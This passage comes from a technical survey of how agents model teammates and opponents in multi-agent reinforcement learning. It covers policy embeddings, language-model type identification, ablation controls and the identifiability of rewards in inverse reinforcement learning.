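Context length may also have mattered. Each recorded learning history covers 146 episodes, but the standard context of 500 steps covers only five. A learner improves very little in five episodes, so AD could predict its next action quite well by treating the learner's skill as fixed. Contexts of up to 10,000 steps, or 100 episodes, should reduce this problem. They helped in some easier settings but made little difference in the hardest ones.

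These results count against the idea that a sequence model will learn to infer its partners simply from enough recordings of other agents learning. They are much weaker evidence about agents that learn by trial and error with varied partners, because the benchmark didn't include any. The closest was an offline version of AMAGO, a method that trains a sequence model to maximise return. It scored 8.3 on familiar layouts and 3.4 on new ones, with no clear improvement during play. But it learned from the same fixed recordings, so it couldn't try its own ways of probing a partner and learn from the results. The agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues and of Murgoci and colleagues could do this throughout training.

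Imitation can also work. *CooT* (2025) trains a transformer to predict the best response to a partner from their interaction history. It outperformed strong baselines with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked and a football game, and also did well with human partners. Success with in-context learning probably depends heavily on which partners and histories the model trains on.

### Letting a language model name the type

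Another way to avoid training an encoder is to describe a teammate's behaviour in words and ask a general-purpose language model what kind of teammate it is. *RECOLLAB* (Wallace, Siddique and Cao, 2025) did this with OpenAI's GPT-5 in the original Overcooked. The five types of teammate had been trained with different bonuses, such as extra reward for picking up plates or for putting onions in the pot.

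For the first 20 of an episode's 400 steps, the agent follows a default policy while a program records features of the teammate's behaviour, such as how long it stands near the plates. GPT-5 receives a description of these features and a rubric listing their typical values for each type of teammate. In the full system, ReCollab, it also receives the five most similar examples from a database of labelled episodes. GPT-5 then picks a type, and the agent plays a stored best response to that type for the rest of the episode.

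Wallace and colleagues compared this with several alternatives. CoLLAB is the same system without the examples. PLASTIC updates beliefs over the types with Bayes' rule, and logistic regression is a simple classifier that uses the same features as GPT-5. Each cell gives the accuracy in naming the type, followed by the return.

| Method | Cramped Room | Asymmetric Advantage | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
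| ReCollab | 92%, 120.8 | 77%, 181.6 | 96%, 146.4 |
| CoLLAB | 66%, 103.2 | 39%, 149.6 | 35%, 66.4 |
| PLASTIC | 81%, 119.2 | 69%, 200.8 | 58%, 133.6 |
| Logistic regression | 96%, 129.6 | 69%, 200.8 | 81%, 140.0 |
| True type known from the start | –, 188.0 | –, 272.0 | –, 188.0 |

GPT-5 needed the examples. With only the rubric, it was less accurate than PLASTIC in every layout. With the examples, it was more accurate than logistic regression in two of the three layouts, but it earned more reward in only one, and by much less than the variation between runs. Much of GPT-5's performance seems to have come from the features, which a simple classifier could use nearly as well as a large language model.

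In Asymmetric Advantage, ReCollab identified the teammate's type correctly more often than logistic regression did, but its returns were lower. They were even slightly below those of an agent that kept the default policy throughout (189.6). Some mistakes reduce returns more than others, because a best response to the wrong type may work well with one teammate and badly with another. ReCollab also chooses a policy only once, so it can't correct a mistake later in the episode. In Coordination Ring, accuracy was close to chance after five steps of observation and nearly perfect after 20, but both accuracy and returns fell with longer observation periods.

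ReCollab doesn't use a trained encoder, but it still has a separate model of the teammate. It also has the main weakness of type-based reasoning, since it can only choose among the five types on its list. Every test teammate belonged to one of those types, so the experiment doesn't show how GPT-5 would interpret a teammate that fits none of them.

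## How the representations compare when tested side by side

As ReCollab's results showed, an observer can identify its teammate more accurately and still earn less reward. Researchers therefore need separate tests for how much an embedding reveals about an agent and how much it helps an observer play. They usually measure the first with probes on a frozen encoder, and the second by comparing the observer's returns with and without the embedding.

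### Predicting payoffs in poker

Wang and colleagues compared how much information different policy embeddings contain. Their main games were Kuhn poker, which has 12 information states, and Leduc poker, which has 936. An information state is everything a player knows when choosing an action, including the betting so far.

Wang and colleagues needed hundreds of different policies for each game. The simplest source was untrained neural networks with random weights. With the software's default settings, these networks behaved almost identically. When holding a jack, they checked about half the time, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Wang and colleagues therefore drew the weights differently, which raised the standard deviation to 31 points. They also trained policies with two methods, PSRO and NeuPL. PSRO trains each new policy as a best response to a mixture of earlier ones.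 NeuPL works similarly but stores all the policies in one network that takes a vector as an extra input, so each policy has its own embedding.

Two of the encoders learned from behaviour alone. One was Grover and colleagues' mean-pooling encoder with the hybrid loss, and the other was a transformer that read trajectories in order. A contrastive loss trained the transformer to match two trajectories of the same policy against different opponents and to separate them from other policies' trajectories.

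Other encoders had access to the policy network itself. A weight autoencoder compressed the network's weights into a short vector and reconstructed them. A "functional" encoder did the same, but its loss compared the actions of the original and reconstructed networks instead of their weights. Wang and colleagues also tested the raw weights and a table of the policy's action probabilities in every information state, neither of which needs training.

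They set five tasks:

- predict a policy's payoff against an opponent that acts at random
- predict the payoff when two given policies play each other
- predict how much a best response would win against a policy
- play a good response to a policy, given only its embedding
- identify which of 500 policies produced a trajectory

The three prediction tasks used a linear predictor, so it could use only information that the embedding held in a simple form. The next table gives the reduction in squared error compared with always guessing the average payoff. A negative number means the predictions were worse than this guess. All the policies were random networks.

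| Representation | Kuhn, random opponent | Leduc, random opponent | Kuhn, two policies | Leduc, two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pooling | 72.4% | 32.3% | 51.6% | 18.7% |
| Ordered transformer | 71.1% | 27.8% | 47.2% | 8.6% |
| Complete action table | 71.9% | 22.0% | 78.0% | out of memory |
| Functional encoder | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Weight autoencoder | 0.0% | 0.0% | −10.0% | −5.1% |
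| Raw weights | −16.9% | −10.3% | −6.9% | −3.6% |

A few recorded games were far more informative to a linear predictor than a policy's weights, which were useless to it even though they fully determine the policy's behaviour. Very different weights can produce the same behaviour, and the predictor could not compute what a network would do from its weights.

The complete action table also fully specifies the policy, so its imperfect scores reflect the limits of the predictor. A payoff depends on products of action probabilities, such as the chance that a player checks and later calls a bet, and not on a weighted sum of them. In Leduc, the table has 2,808 entries, almost three times the number of policies in the experiment, so a predictor can easily fit accidental patterns. Mean pooling compressed the evidence into 128 numbers and did better. Those numbers can't contain more information about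 the policy than the table does, but they store it in a more usable form.

Mean pooling's advantage over the transformer was small in Kuhn poker but consistent across games. Wang and colleagues repeated the two payoff tests in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with about 1,000 information states, and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, which has about 500,000 and in which players can't see each other's marks. Over four games, two tests and three training runs, mean pooling had the lower error in 23 of 24 comparisons. The largest gap was in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe against a random opponent, where mean pooling reduced the error by 48.5% and the transformer by 9.0%. For two policies in the same game, the reductions were 45.3% and 43.0%.

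Testing on random networks may make the task look easier than it is, because some of them play far worse than others. Wang and colleagues also tested policies that PSRO had trained to play well. In Kuhn poker, the transformer reduced the error on these policies by 20.4% for a random opponent and 19.4% for two policies, compared with 71.1% and 47.2% on random networks. They did not report results for mean pooling on the PSRO policies.

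### Recognising one agent among 500

The ranking reversed on identification. Wang and colleagues computed embeddings from ten trajectories of each policy, trained a linear classifier on five of them and tested it on the other five. Guessing would be right 0.2% of the time.

| Game | Mean pooling | Ordered transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 25.7% | 47.9% |
| Leduc poker | 38.9% | 57.8% |
| Liar's Dice | 76.6% | 89.5% |
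| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 95.8% | 97.5% |

Both encoders did better in the larger games, probably because larger games give two random policies more situations in which to differ. The transformer's advantage was greatest when evidence was scarce. With a single trajectory per policy, a nearest-neighbour classifier recognised 33.1% of the Kuhn players from the transformer's embeddings and 18.2% from the mean-pooled ones. When the task was only to sort players into five levels of aggression, the two encoders did about equally well.

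An encoder can be better at one of these tests and worse at the other because the tests depend on different information. Suppose two poker players differ only in a situation that rarely arises and involves little money. An encoder must represent that difference to tell them apart, but their winnings can be predicted accurately without it. Wang and colleagues suggest another reason. The transformer's loss compares only the directions of vectors, so the transformer may discard information that a payoff predictor could have used from their lengths.

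### Order or training loss?

It is tempting to conclude that keeping the order helps to identify agents and discarding it helps to predict payoffs. The experiment can't show this, because the two encoders also differ in their training loss. Write $S$ for the identification score, with $T$ for the transformer, $M$ for mean pooling, $C$ for the contrastive loss and $H$ for the hybrid of imitation and identification. The 22-point difference in Kuhn poker has two parts:

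$$S(T,C)-S(M,H) = \underbrace{\big[S(T,C)-S(M,C)\big]}_{\text{change of encoder}} + \underbrace{\big[S(M,C)-S(M,H)\big]}_{\text{change of loss}}$$

Nobody has measured $S(M,C)$, the score of a mean-pooling encoder with the contrastive loss, so either the encoder or the loss could account for the whole difference. The two encoders also differ in more than their use of order. A transformer can give informative samples more weight, and in this experiment it also received rewards, which the mean-pooling encoder didn't.

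A better experiment would use both losses to train each of three encoders, which would be mean pooling, a transformer with positional information, and the same transformer without it. All three would receive the same observation-action pairs and produce vectors of the same size. Since a transformer without positional information can't detect order, comparing the two transformers would measure the effect of order alone. Comparing the two losses on the same encoder would measure the effect of the loss.

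I expect sample order to matter little for the policies in this study, because they are fixed and depend only on the information state. If the recorded observations include the betting so far, the order of the samples adds no evidence, by the cancellation argument in the second section. The experiment should therefore also include players that react to earlier hands, such as one that bluffs more after a loss. If the ordered transformer did better only with those players, order would be the likely reason.

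Changing only the loss has had mixed effects so far. Grover and colleagues tested two environments and found that a different loss separated agents best in each.

### Knowing who the opponent is and how to beat it

Predicting the payoff between two policies may sound like exactly what an observer needs for choosing a response. But the linear predictor in this test has the form

$$\hat y = w_1^\top z_1 + w_2^\top z_2 + b$$

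The additive predictor sums a score for each player, so it ranks the possible responses in the same order whoever the opponent is. It can't represent that bluffing works against a cautious player and fails against one who always calls. With the complete action table, it still removed 78% of the error in Kuhn poker, so most of the variation in payoffs among these random policies must come from how well each one plays in general.

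In an appendix, Wang and colleagues directly tested the choice of response to an opponent. They used 50 unfamiliar opponents and a library of 450 policies whose results against one another were known. To estimate how a library policy would do against an unfamiliar opponent, they averaged its results against the rest of the library, giving more weight to policies whose embeddings resembled the opponent's. They chose the policy with the highest estimate.

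In Liar's Dice, choosing the best policy for each opponent earned an average of 0.538. Always using the policy with the best overall record earned 0.343, and choosing with the transformer's embeddings earned 0.351. The transformer's embeddings achieved about 4% of the possible gain over the best overall policy in Liar's Dice and about 1% in Leduc poker, where the result was not statistically significant. The mean-pooled embeddings did no better than the best overall policy in either game. They all pointed in similar directions, so every opponent looked like an average of the whole library.

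Wang and colleagues conclude that the embeddings contain enough information to recognise an opponent but not enough to exploit it. They trained a new similarity measure to reflect payoffs, but it didn't improve the choice, which supports their conclusion. However, the new measure was still a linear transformation, and a network trained to respond to the embeddings might extract more information.

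The task of playing a response from an embedding could settle this, but the paper's main results for that task, and for predicting a best response's winnings, cover only raw weights, the weight autoencoder and NeuPL, and neither behaviour-based encoder. NeuPL's vectors reduced the error in predicting a best response's winnings by 19.3% in Kuhn and 79.5% in Leduc. In Kuhn, a network responding with the correct NeuPL vectors earned 0.085, compared with 0.038 for a network trained with random vectors and 0.179 for a true best response. In Leduc, the figures were 0.260, 0.080 and 0.924. These vectors described NeuPL's own policies, so the scores aren't comparable with those of the other encoders.

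*Metric Policy Representations for Opponent Modeling* (2021) also suggests that an embedding can distinguish agents without helping another agent play against them. It compared several embeddings as inputs to a PPO agent in a game with continuous actions. Against unfamiliar opponents, the PPO agent failed to learn an effective policy both when it had no embedding and when its embedding was trained with a triplet loss. With an embedding trained to predict actions, the agent did well early in training, but its reward later declined.

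### Foraging in fog

In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) studied how an opponent model affects play. Two agents race to collect food on an 11-by-11 grid. They can see only two squares away ("thick fog") or five ("thin fog"), and walls block their view. Each item is worth one point, split evenly if both agents reach it together. One map has five items close together in the centre, and the other has seven scattered behind walls. Both maps are symmetrical, so two equally good players would average 2.5 points each on the first and 3.5 on the second.

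The opponent model is a transformer that reads up to 50 of the observer's past observations and predicts where the opponent is heading. It outputs a heatmap with one probability for each square. The training label for each moment is the food that the opponent went on to collect. The heatmap is an extra input to a Q-learning network, which chooses the observer's actions. Because the model predicts a goal rather than a whole policy, the experiment tests whether modelling helps at all, not which embedding is best.

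Petran and Edelkamp pretrained the transformer on games between hand-written players. Without pretraining, the early heatmaps were noise, and the Q-learning network learned to ignore them permanently. The baseline used the same Q-learning network without the heatmap.

Both agents trained against a greedy opponent, which goes to the nearest food unless it believes the observer is closer. In testing, they also faced a simple forager and a tracker. The forager picks an item at random and goes to it. The tracker sees the whole map, races to the food nearest the observer and waits there to keep the observer from getting it.

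The results depended heavily on how many future rewards the learning method used. One-step learning is ordinary Q-learning, which uses only the next reward and the network's own estimate of what follows. Three-step learning uses the next three rewards. One-step learning was unstable for the baseline because rewards were rare, so the network learned mostly from its own poor estimates.

The table gives the average number of points by which the agent with the opponent model beat the baseline on the scattered map. The "blank" columns give the difference after Petran and Edelkamp replaced the heatmap with zeros during testing.

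| Opponent and fog | Three-step | Three-step, blank | One-step | One-step, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, thick | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.71 | +0.28 |
| Greedy, thin | +0.41 | −0.07 | +1.50 | +0.84 |
| Simple, thick | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.66 | +0.42 |
| Simple, thin | +0.52 | +0.28 | +1.16 | +0.92 |
| Tracker, thick | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.52 | +0.52 |
| Tracker, thin | +0.02 | −0.10 | +1.13 | +0.87 |

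With three-step learning, both agents trained well, and the opponent model helped against the two foragers. In five of the six rows, blanking the heatmap removed the whole advantage, so the agent was using the heatmap during play. With one-step learning, the agent kept at least part of its advantage without the heatmap. Here the opponent model seems to have helped mainly by making training more stable. One baseline run on this map collapsed completely and is excluded from the thick-fog results for one-step learning. No run with the opponent model collapsed on either map.

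Modelling brought little or no gain in three conditions:

- *The opponent was a tracker and the baseline had trained well.* The differences of 0.12 and 0.02 were smaller than the variation between runs. A forager's target is new information to the observer, but a tracker's target depends on where the observer is, which the observer already knows.
- *Food was close together.* On the dense map, wherever the baseline trained successfully, the advantage was at most 0.13 against the foragers and 0.23 against the tracker. An agent that loses a race there can quickly reach another item.
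- *The fog was thin and both agents had a map of where they believed the food and the opponent to be.* Against the greedy opponent, averaged over both learning methods, this map reduced the advantage from 0.96 to 0.04. In thick fog, it fell only from 0.90 to 0.60.

The effect of the belief map points to a weakness in the comparison. The opponent model received past observations, while the baseline's network received only the current one. Some of the gain may therefore have come from access to past observations, which a recurrent network could use without an opponent model. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues also used a baseline without memory, though one of the modelling methods they tested still performed worse than this baseline in a predator-prey setting.

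Petran and Edelkamp used only three training runs per condition, and several differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The opponent model's earlier training also included players similar to the simple forager, so the forager was not entirely new to it, although it was new to the Q-learning network.

Tuning can also distort such comparisons. For each combination of method and task, *JaxAHT* tried up to 140 settings and chose among them using a separate group of teammates. Returns varied widely with the settings, so a method can appear better only because its designers tuned it more carefully than the baseline.

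### A wrong embedding and a true label

An agent with an embedding might outperform the baseline because its network is larger or its training was steadier. A useful control is to give the trained agent the wrong information about its opponent, such as a blank heatmap or another agent's vector. If its return stays the same, it isn't using the information about the opponent. On the dense map in thick fog, with one-step learning, blanking the heatmap lowered the average score against the greedy opponent only from 2.18 to 2.13. Nearly all of the 0.57-point advantage over the baseline remained, so it must have come from training.

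A fall in the return after swapping vectors is harder to interpret, because it can be larger than the benefit of having the correct vector. Suppose a tagger has learned to chase two runners, one that always hides in the north and one that always hides in the south, and meets them equally often. With the discounted rewards from the first section, its average return is 0.73 with the correct vector, 0.39 with the other runner's vector, and 0.56 if it has no vector and picks a corner at random. Swapping the vectors lowers the return by 0.34, which shows that the tagger relies on the vector, but having the correct vector raises the return by only 0.17 compared with having none.

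A vector of zeros adds another complication, because the agent may never have received one in training. In Grover and colleagues' experiment, zeros reduced performance more than a different opponent's vector did. Petran and Edelkamp warn that their blank heatmap both removes information and gives the network an unfamiliar input. The unfamiliar input could be why the blinded agent scored 0.47 points less than the baseline in thick fog. A heatmap from another game would have been a better control. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem in the response task by training a separate network with random vectors from the start.

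The opposite control is to tell the agent exactly which opponent it is facing, using a label for a familiar opponent or a full description of a new one. If this doesn't raise the agent's return, either knowing the opponent has no benefit in that game or the agent can't use the knowledge, and a better encoder wouldn't help. If the true label raises the return but the embedding doesn't, the problem is in the encoder or its data.

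*RevengeBench* (2026) used this control with language models that try to beat opponents written as computer programs. All five models won most often when they had the opponent's source code, less often with a version reconstructed from its behaviour, and least often with no information. For GPT-5, the three results were almost the same, because it already played well without any information. A test with GPT-5 alone would have shown almost no benefit from even a perfect opponent model.

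Giving a model true information about an opponent can also help separate errors in inferring that information from errors in using it. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested language models against programs with known rules in a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. Both a small fine-tuned model and GPT-5.4 could use information about the opponent much better than they could infer it. The small model, trained to predict the opponent's action probabilities, had a squared error of 0.012 when the prompt gave the opponent's type and settings, and 0.052 when it had to infer them from earlier rounds. GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 66.7% of decisions without being told what the opponent believed, and in 96.3% when told.

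However, the result with true information is not always an upper limit. Some agents in *JaxAHT* scored higher with a teammate than a PPO agent trained only with that teammate, apparently because training with many partners had taught them skills that were hard to learn from one. The benefit of modelling other agents also depends on how the agent plans. *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* (2020) gave opponent models of varying accuracy to two planning algorithms in a real-time strategy game. Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible moves, almost always did better with a model, even an inaccurate one. The other algorithm, which improves whole plans by random mutation, benefited only when the model was accurate.

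## What observed behaviour leaves undetermined

Some errors in a model of another agent come from the encoder, and a better network or training loss can reduce them. Others remain even with a perfect encoder, because the samples fit several agents equally well. This is true even when the observed agent's policy never changes.

### Situations missing from the record

If two candidate policies $\mu$ and $\mu'$ act alike in every state in the record $D$, they give the record the same probability. By Bayes' rule, the odds between them stay where they started:

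$$\frac{P(\mu \mid D)}{P(\mu' \mid D)} = \frac{P(\mu)}{P(\mu')}$$

The observer may still predict well in an unvisited state, but only because of what it learned from other agents. If most training runners that turned left at fork A turned right at fork B, the observer will predict a right turn at fork B for a new runner it has seen only turning left at fork A.

Gaps are common even in long records. A state that appears in each sample with probability 0.01 is absent from 100 independent samples with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 300 samples. If a game has 20 such states, a record of 100 samples will miss about seven of them on average. Successive steps of one episode resemble each other, so a real trajectory usually covers fewer states than the same number of independent samples would.

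More data will eventually fill these gaps, unless the players' own behaviour keeps them from ever reaching a state. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one opponent might always cooperate, while another cooperates until the observer defects once and then defects forever. An observer that always cooperates will see the same sequence of actions from both, however long they play. If it defected every round instead, it would earn 5 points a round against the first opponent, but only 1 a round against the second after the opening round.

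### Beliefs that play never tests

Suppose the observer wrongly believes that its opponent is the unforgiving kind. The observer then cooperates, which earns 3 points a round, and never sees anything that contradicts its belief. The opponent may be cooperating because it has the same false belief about the observer.

In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (1993), Fudenberg and Levine gave that name to situations in which each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play. The beliefs can still be wrong about what would happen otherwise. A Nash equilibrium is stricter because it also requires correct beliefs about untested situations.

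With two players and a single set of beliefs for each, the difference doesn't show in the outcome, because any outcome of a self-confirming equilibrium is also the outcome of some Nash equilibrium (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009, *Learning and Equilibrium*). In the example, two players who really were unforgiving would also cooperate forever. But this equivalence is of little use to an observer that could be earning 5 points a round instead of 3.

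An observer that makes the opposite mistake, expecting an unforgiving opponent to tolerate defection, will defect and discover the error in the next round, though by then the damage is permanent. In *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (2009), Fudenberg and Levine contrast false beliefs that make an action look good, which lead someone to try it and so produce evidence, with those that make an action look bad, which can last much longer because they produce no evidence.

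In one example, an agency sets patent policy for two countries. A foreign investor earns 2 in a country that grants it a monopoly and 1 in a country that makes it compete, while the country gains 1 under monopoly and 3 under competition. Both countries normally grant monopolies. Occasionally one refuses, and the investor moves everything to the other. The agency concludes that refusing drives investment away. But if both countries refused, the investor would still invest, since earning 1 is better than earning nothing, and the total gain per country would rise from 3 to 4.

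The agency could have worked this out from the investor's payoffs without trying the policy. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a stricter version of self-confirming equilibrium, in which players use what they know about their opponents' payoffs to form beliefs about untested situations. The same reasoning would help an observer that knew what the other agent wanted.

### Two teammates who differ only on a new action

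The same problem arises when robots learn teamwork from demonstrations. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Act*, point out that two teammates may respond the same way to every demonstrated action but in opposite ways to a new one. If two robots are carrying an object and one always turned immediately in the demonstrations, the recordings don't show whether its partner would use a pause to improve its grip.

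Their method, CARE, generates the missing evidence in a simulator. The robot's ordinary policy, trained by imitation, proposes a "nominal" action. CARE adds five alternatives, such as waiting, retreating or slowing down. The simulator then runs each candidate action $k$ in two ways from the same starting point. In the reactive branch, the teammates respond to what the robot does. In the replay branch, they repeat the commands they would have given after the nominal action. With $U$ for how well the team does and 0 for the nominal action, CARE calculates

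$$D_k = U_k^{\text{replay}} - U_0^{\text{replay}}, \qquad A_k = U_k^{\text{reactive}} - U_0^{\text{reactive}}, \qquad R_k = A_k - D_k$$

$D_k$ is the direct effect of choosing action $k$, $A_k$ is its total effect, and $R_k$ is the part due to the teammates' adaptation. For instance, waiting might have an effect of $-0.1$ on the team if the partner didn't adapt, but $0.3$ if the partner used the time to finish its grip. Then $D_k = -0.1$, $A_k = 0.3$ and $R_k = 0.4$. A network learns to predict all three from the robot's own history, so the robot doesn't need the simulator when it acts.

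In 108 of 180 test decisions, accounting for teammates' reactions changed which action was best. In those decisions, a selector that used only direct effects achieved 6% of the possible improvement over the nominal action. One trained only on total effects achieved 39%, and CARE achieved 56%. A version trained to predict each branch's outcome had the same information as CARE but achieved 45%, so training on $R_k$ explicitly seems to help.

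On six simulated tasks, CARE succeeded in 85.8% of trials, compared with 72.5% for the best competing method. Most of this lead came from the nominal policy, which succeeded in 80.8% of trials without the selector. The selector added about six successes in 120 trials. On two real-robot tasks, it raised the number of successes from 33 to 37 out of 40.

In CARE, the simulated teammates all used the same nominal policy as the robot, so the simulator could show how they would react. With an unfamiliar partner, developers would first have to choose a policy to simulate, and the demonstrations can't determine which one is right if two policies fit them equally well. CARE is therefore a good way to learn about reactions when the developers control the whole team, but it doesn't solve the problem for unfamiliar partners.

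### What choices reveal about values

An observer that knew the other agent's values could predict its behaviour in new situations, as the patent agency could have done. How much of those values can it recover from actions? A common assumption is that agents choose better actions more often, with probabilities

$$\mu(b \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_2(s,b)/\tau}}{\sum_{b'} e^{Q_2(s,b')/\tau}}$$

where $Q_2(s,b)$ is the modelled agent's own action value and $\tau$ controls how random its choices are. The denominator is the same for every action in a state, so it disappears when one takes the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities:

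$$Q_2(s,b) - Q_2(s,b') = \tau\,\log\frac{\mu(b \mid s)}{\mu(b' \mid s)}$$

Action frequencies therefore reveal only differences in value within a state, and only as multiples of $\tau$. If a runner turns left 80% of the time at a fork, left is worth $\tau \log 4 \approx 1.39\,\tau$ more than right. The same 80% could come from a strong preference with noisy choices ($\tau = 1$, a difference of 1.39) or a weaker preference with less noise ($\tau = 0.1$, a difference of 0.139). *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, notes that a change in the scale of the rewards can be indistinguishable from a change in the amount of noise.

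Adding 100 to the value of both exits would also leave the frequencies unchanged, so we can't tell from them whether the runner is about to win or lose. We can still compare differences in value between forks. If the same runner turns left 16 times as often as right at another fork, the difference in value there is twice as large, whatever $\tau$ is, because $\log 16 = 2\log 4$. If a runner always turns left, we learn even less, only that left is better by some unknown amount.

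Rewards are harder to recover than values. Let $h(s)$ be any function of the state, and replace the runner's reward $r$ by

$$r'(s,b) = r(s,b) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

where $P$ gives the transition probabilities with the observer's policy held fixed. The runner in effect pays $h(s)$ when it leaves a state and receives $\gamma h(s')$ for the state it enters. On the next step it pays $h(s')$, which is worth $\gamma h(s')$ after discounting, so the two cancel. Over the whole future only the first payment remains, and every action value in state $s$ changes by the same amount, $-h(s)$. The runner's choices stay the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity remains however much data the observer has.

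Counting the unknowns gives the same answer, since two forks with two exits each have four unknown rewards but only two independent frequencies from which to infer them. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) cites a theorem that makes this precise: for any choice of state values, exactly one reward function explains the observed policy with those values.

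*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an extreme case in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of its observed probability. This model fits the behaviour perfectly, but it describes an agent that turns left for the sake of turning left. If the runner was trying to reach the north corner and someone rebuilds the maze so that the right exit leads there, the runner will start turning right, while the model will still predict left.

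The ambiguity is harmless to an observer that only aims to play well in the old maze, because the observer's own value depends on the runner's policy and not on the reasons for it. The ambiguity matters if the environment changes or if the observer aims to help the runner.

Observing the agent in several environments can remove much of the ambiguity. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that two sufficiently different environments are enough to recover the rewards up to a constant, if the agent follows the formula above and $\tau$ is known. In the rebuilt maze, for example, an agent that wants the north corner behaves differently from one that likes turning left. Two different discount factors in the same environment also suffice.

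The observer must also know what information the agent had. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that recorded data, such as healthcare data, may omit information the decision-maker had, making sensible decisions look like mistakes. For example, if a runner avoids its favourite corner because it has heard the tagger there, it will seem to dislike the corner if the record leaves out the sound. Their method searches for the smallest changes to the recorded observations that would make the agent's actions optimal.

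### Preferences or mistakes

All of this assumes that the agent chooses better actions more often. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what remains if one drops this assumption. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a "planner" $p$, which turns rewards into a policy and includes all the agent's biases. The observer sees only the result, $p(R) = \mu$, and many pairs give the same result. If a runner always hides in the north, for example, these three explanations all fit:

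- It gets a reward for exactly the actions it takes, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- It gets a penalty for exactly those actions, and always picks the worst one available.
- It wants nothing, and its planner produces this policy whatever the rewards are.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner-reward pair. Each of the three explanations needs a program only slightly longer than one for the policy itself. A realistic account of a person's wishes and biases would probably be longer, since it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. Reversing the sign of both the reward and the planner turns any explanation into its opposite and adds almost nothing to the program's length.

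Observing the agent in several environments doesn't resolve the sign reversal either, because an agent that perfectly pursues a goal acts the same in every environment as one that tries to avoid it and perfectly fails. An observer can predict the agent's actions without knowing which explanation is right, but a helper needs to know, because the same action would benefit the runner under one explanation and harm it under the other.

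There are three main replies. First, the rewards are often known, as in a poker game played for money, and the observer can then read departures from good play as mistakes. Second, observing the agent in several environments still helps if one assumes that it is reasonably competent. This rules out a runner that always picks the worst action. Assuming that rewards depend only on places and objects rules out a runner that likes turning left for its own sake. Third, Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people routinely judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. They infer that people must share assumptions about what is normal to want and how people go wrong, and they recommend finding the weakest such assumptions that an algorithm would need.

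These replies seem sufficient for many games, but they depend on the assumptions being right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that a wrong model of how the agent decides still yields a well-defined reward, which may not be the agent's own. The observer cannot tell from the result alone whether this has happened.

When the possible goals are few and the agents pursue them competently, behaviour can be very informative. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) used a version of level-based foraging in which each agent wants only some of three kinds of fruit and the observer gets a noisy signal of its teammate's goals. Adding a network that learned to predict the teammate's actions, much like LIAM's, raised the observer's average return by 5.5% when the signal was almost clean,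 95.2% when it was very noisy, and 142.6% when there was no signal. The teammate's behaviour evidently made up for much of the missing information about its goals.

### Agents unlike those in training

ToMnet did worse with random agents from a population it hadn't trained on, and collecting more samples doesn't always correct such errors. For example, an observer might be trained on two equally common kinds of runner, one that goes north 99% of the time and one that goes south 99% of the time, and then observe a runner that goes north 60% of the time. After 12 moves north and 8 south, the odds in favour of the northern type are $99^4$, or about 96 million to one. The observer predicts north with a probability of 0.99, although the correct figure is 0.60. More samples will usually make it more certain that the runner is the northern type.

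A network may do better than this by placing the new runner's embedding between those of the two familiar groups, but its training doesn't ensure that it will. The training data included no such runners, so the loss never penalised bad predictions about them.

The observer can detect this failure by checking how well its predictions fit. If the runner were the northern type, the observer's average loss per move would be about 0.06, but on these 20 moves it is 1.85. So although the observer is nearly certain which of its two types is the better match, it can tell that neither matches well. The check doesn't work if the unfamiliar agent has so far behaved like a familiar one and differs only in states it hasn't reached.

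Researchers mostly try to prevent the problem by training on more varied agents. Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues review the main methods in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026). The simplest keeps earlier copies of a learning agent as partners. Others reward a population for having varied policies or trajectories, give the partners different reward functions, or mix existing policies to create new ones. A population with varied policies or trajectories can still lack the differences that matter. For example, a tagger trained against a thousand runners that take different routes to the north corner won't be prepared for one that hides in the south.

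### Abilities that carry over to new tasks

Tisnikar and colleagues' own approach needs no population of training partners. They try to infer what a partner can do, which stays the same from one task to the next. In a household, for example, a person may be unable to lift heavy objects or enter certain rooms. They represent these abilities as a list of ones and zeros, $c$. If the partner lacks an ability that an action requires, the action has no effect.

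The method, CE-CM, is given the goal of each task and the rewards. After a task, it draws 500 random lists of abilities, plans how a team with each list of abilities would have done the task, and keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. An ability's estimated probability is the share of the kept lists that include it. CE-CM then plans the next task using the abilities with a probability above 0.5.

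In a simulated household with 20 abilities, the estimates were almost perfect after five tasks. The simulated human could correct the robot when their plans conflicted. The share of actions needing correction fell from about 75% to below 30% with a highly capable partner, and to below 5% with a less capable one.

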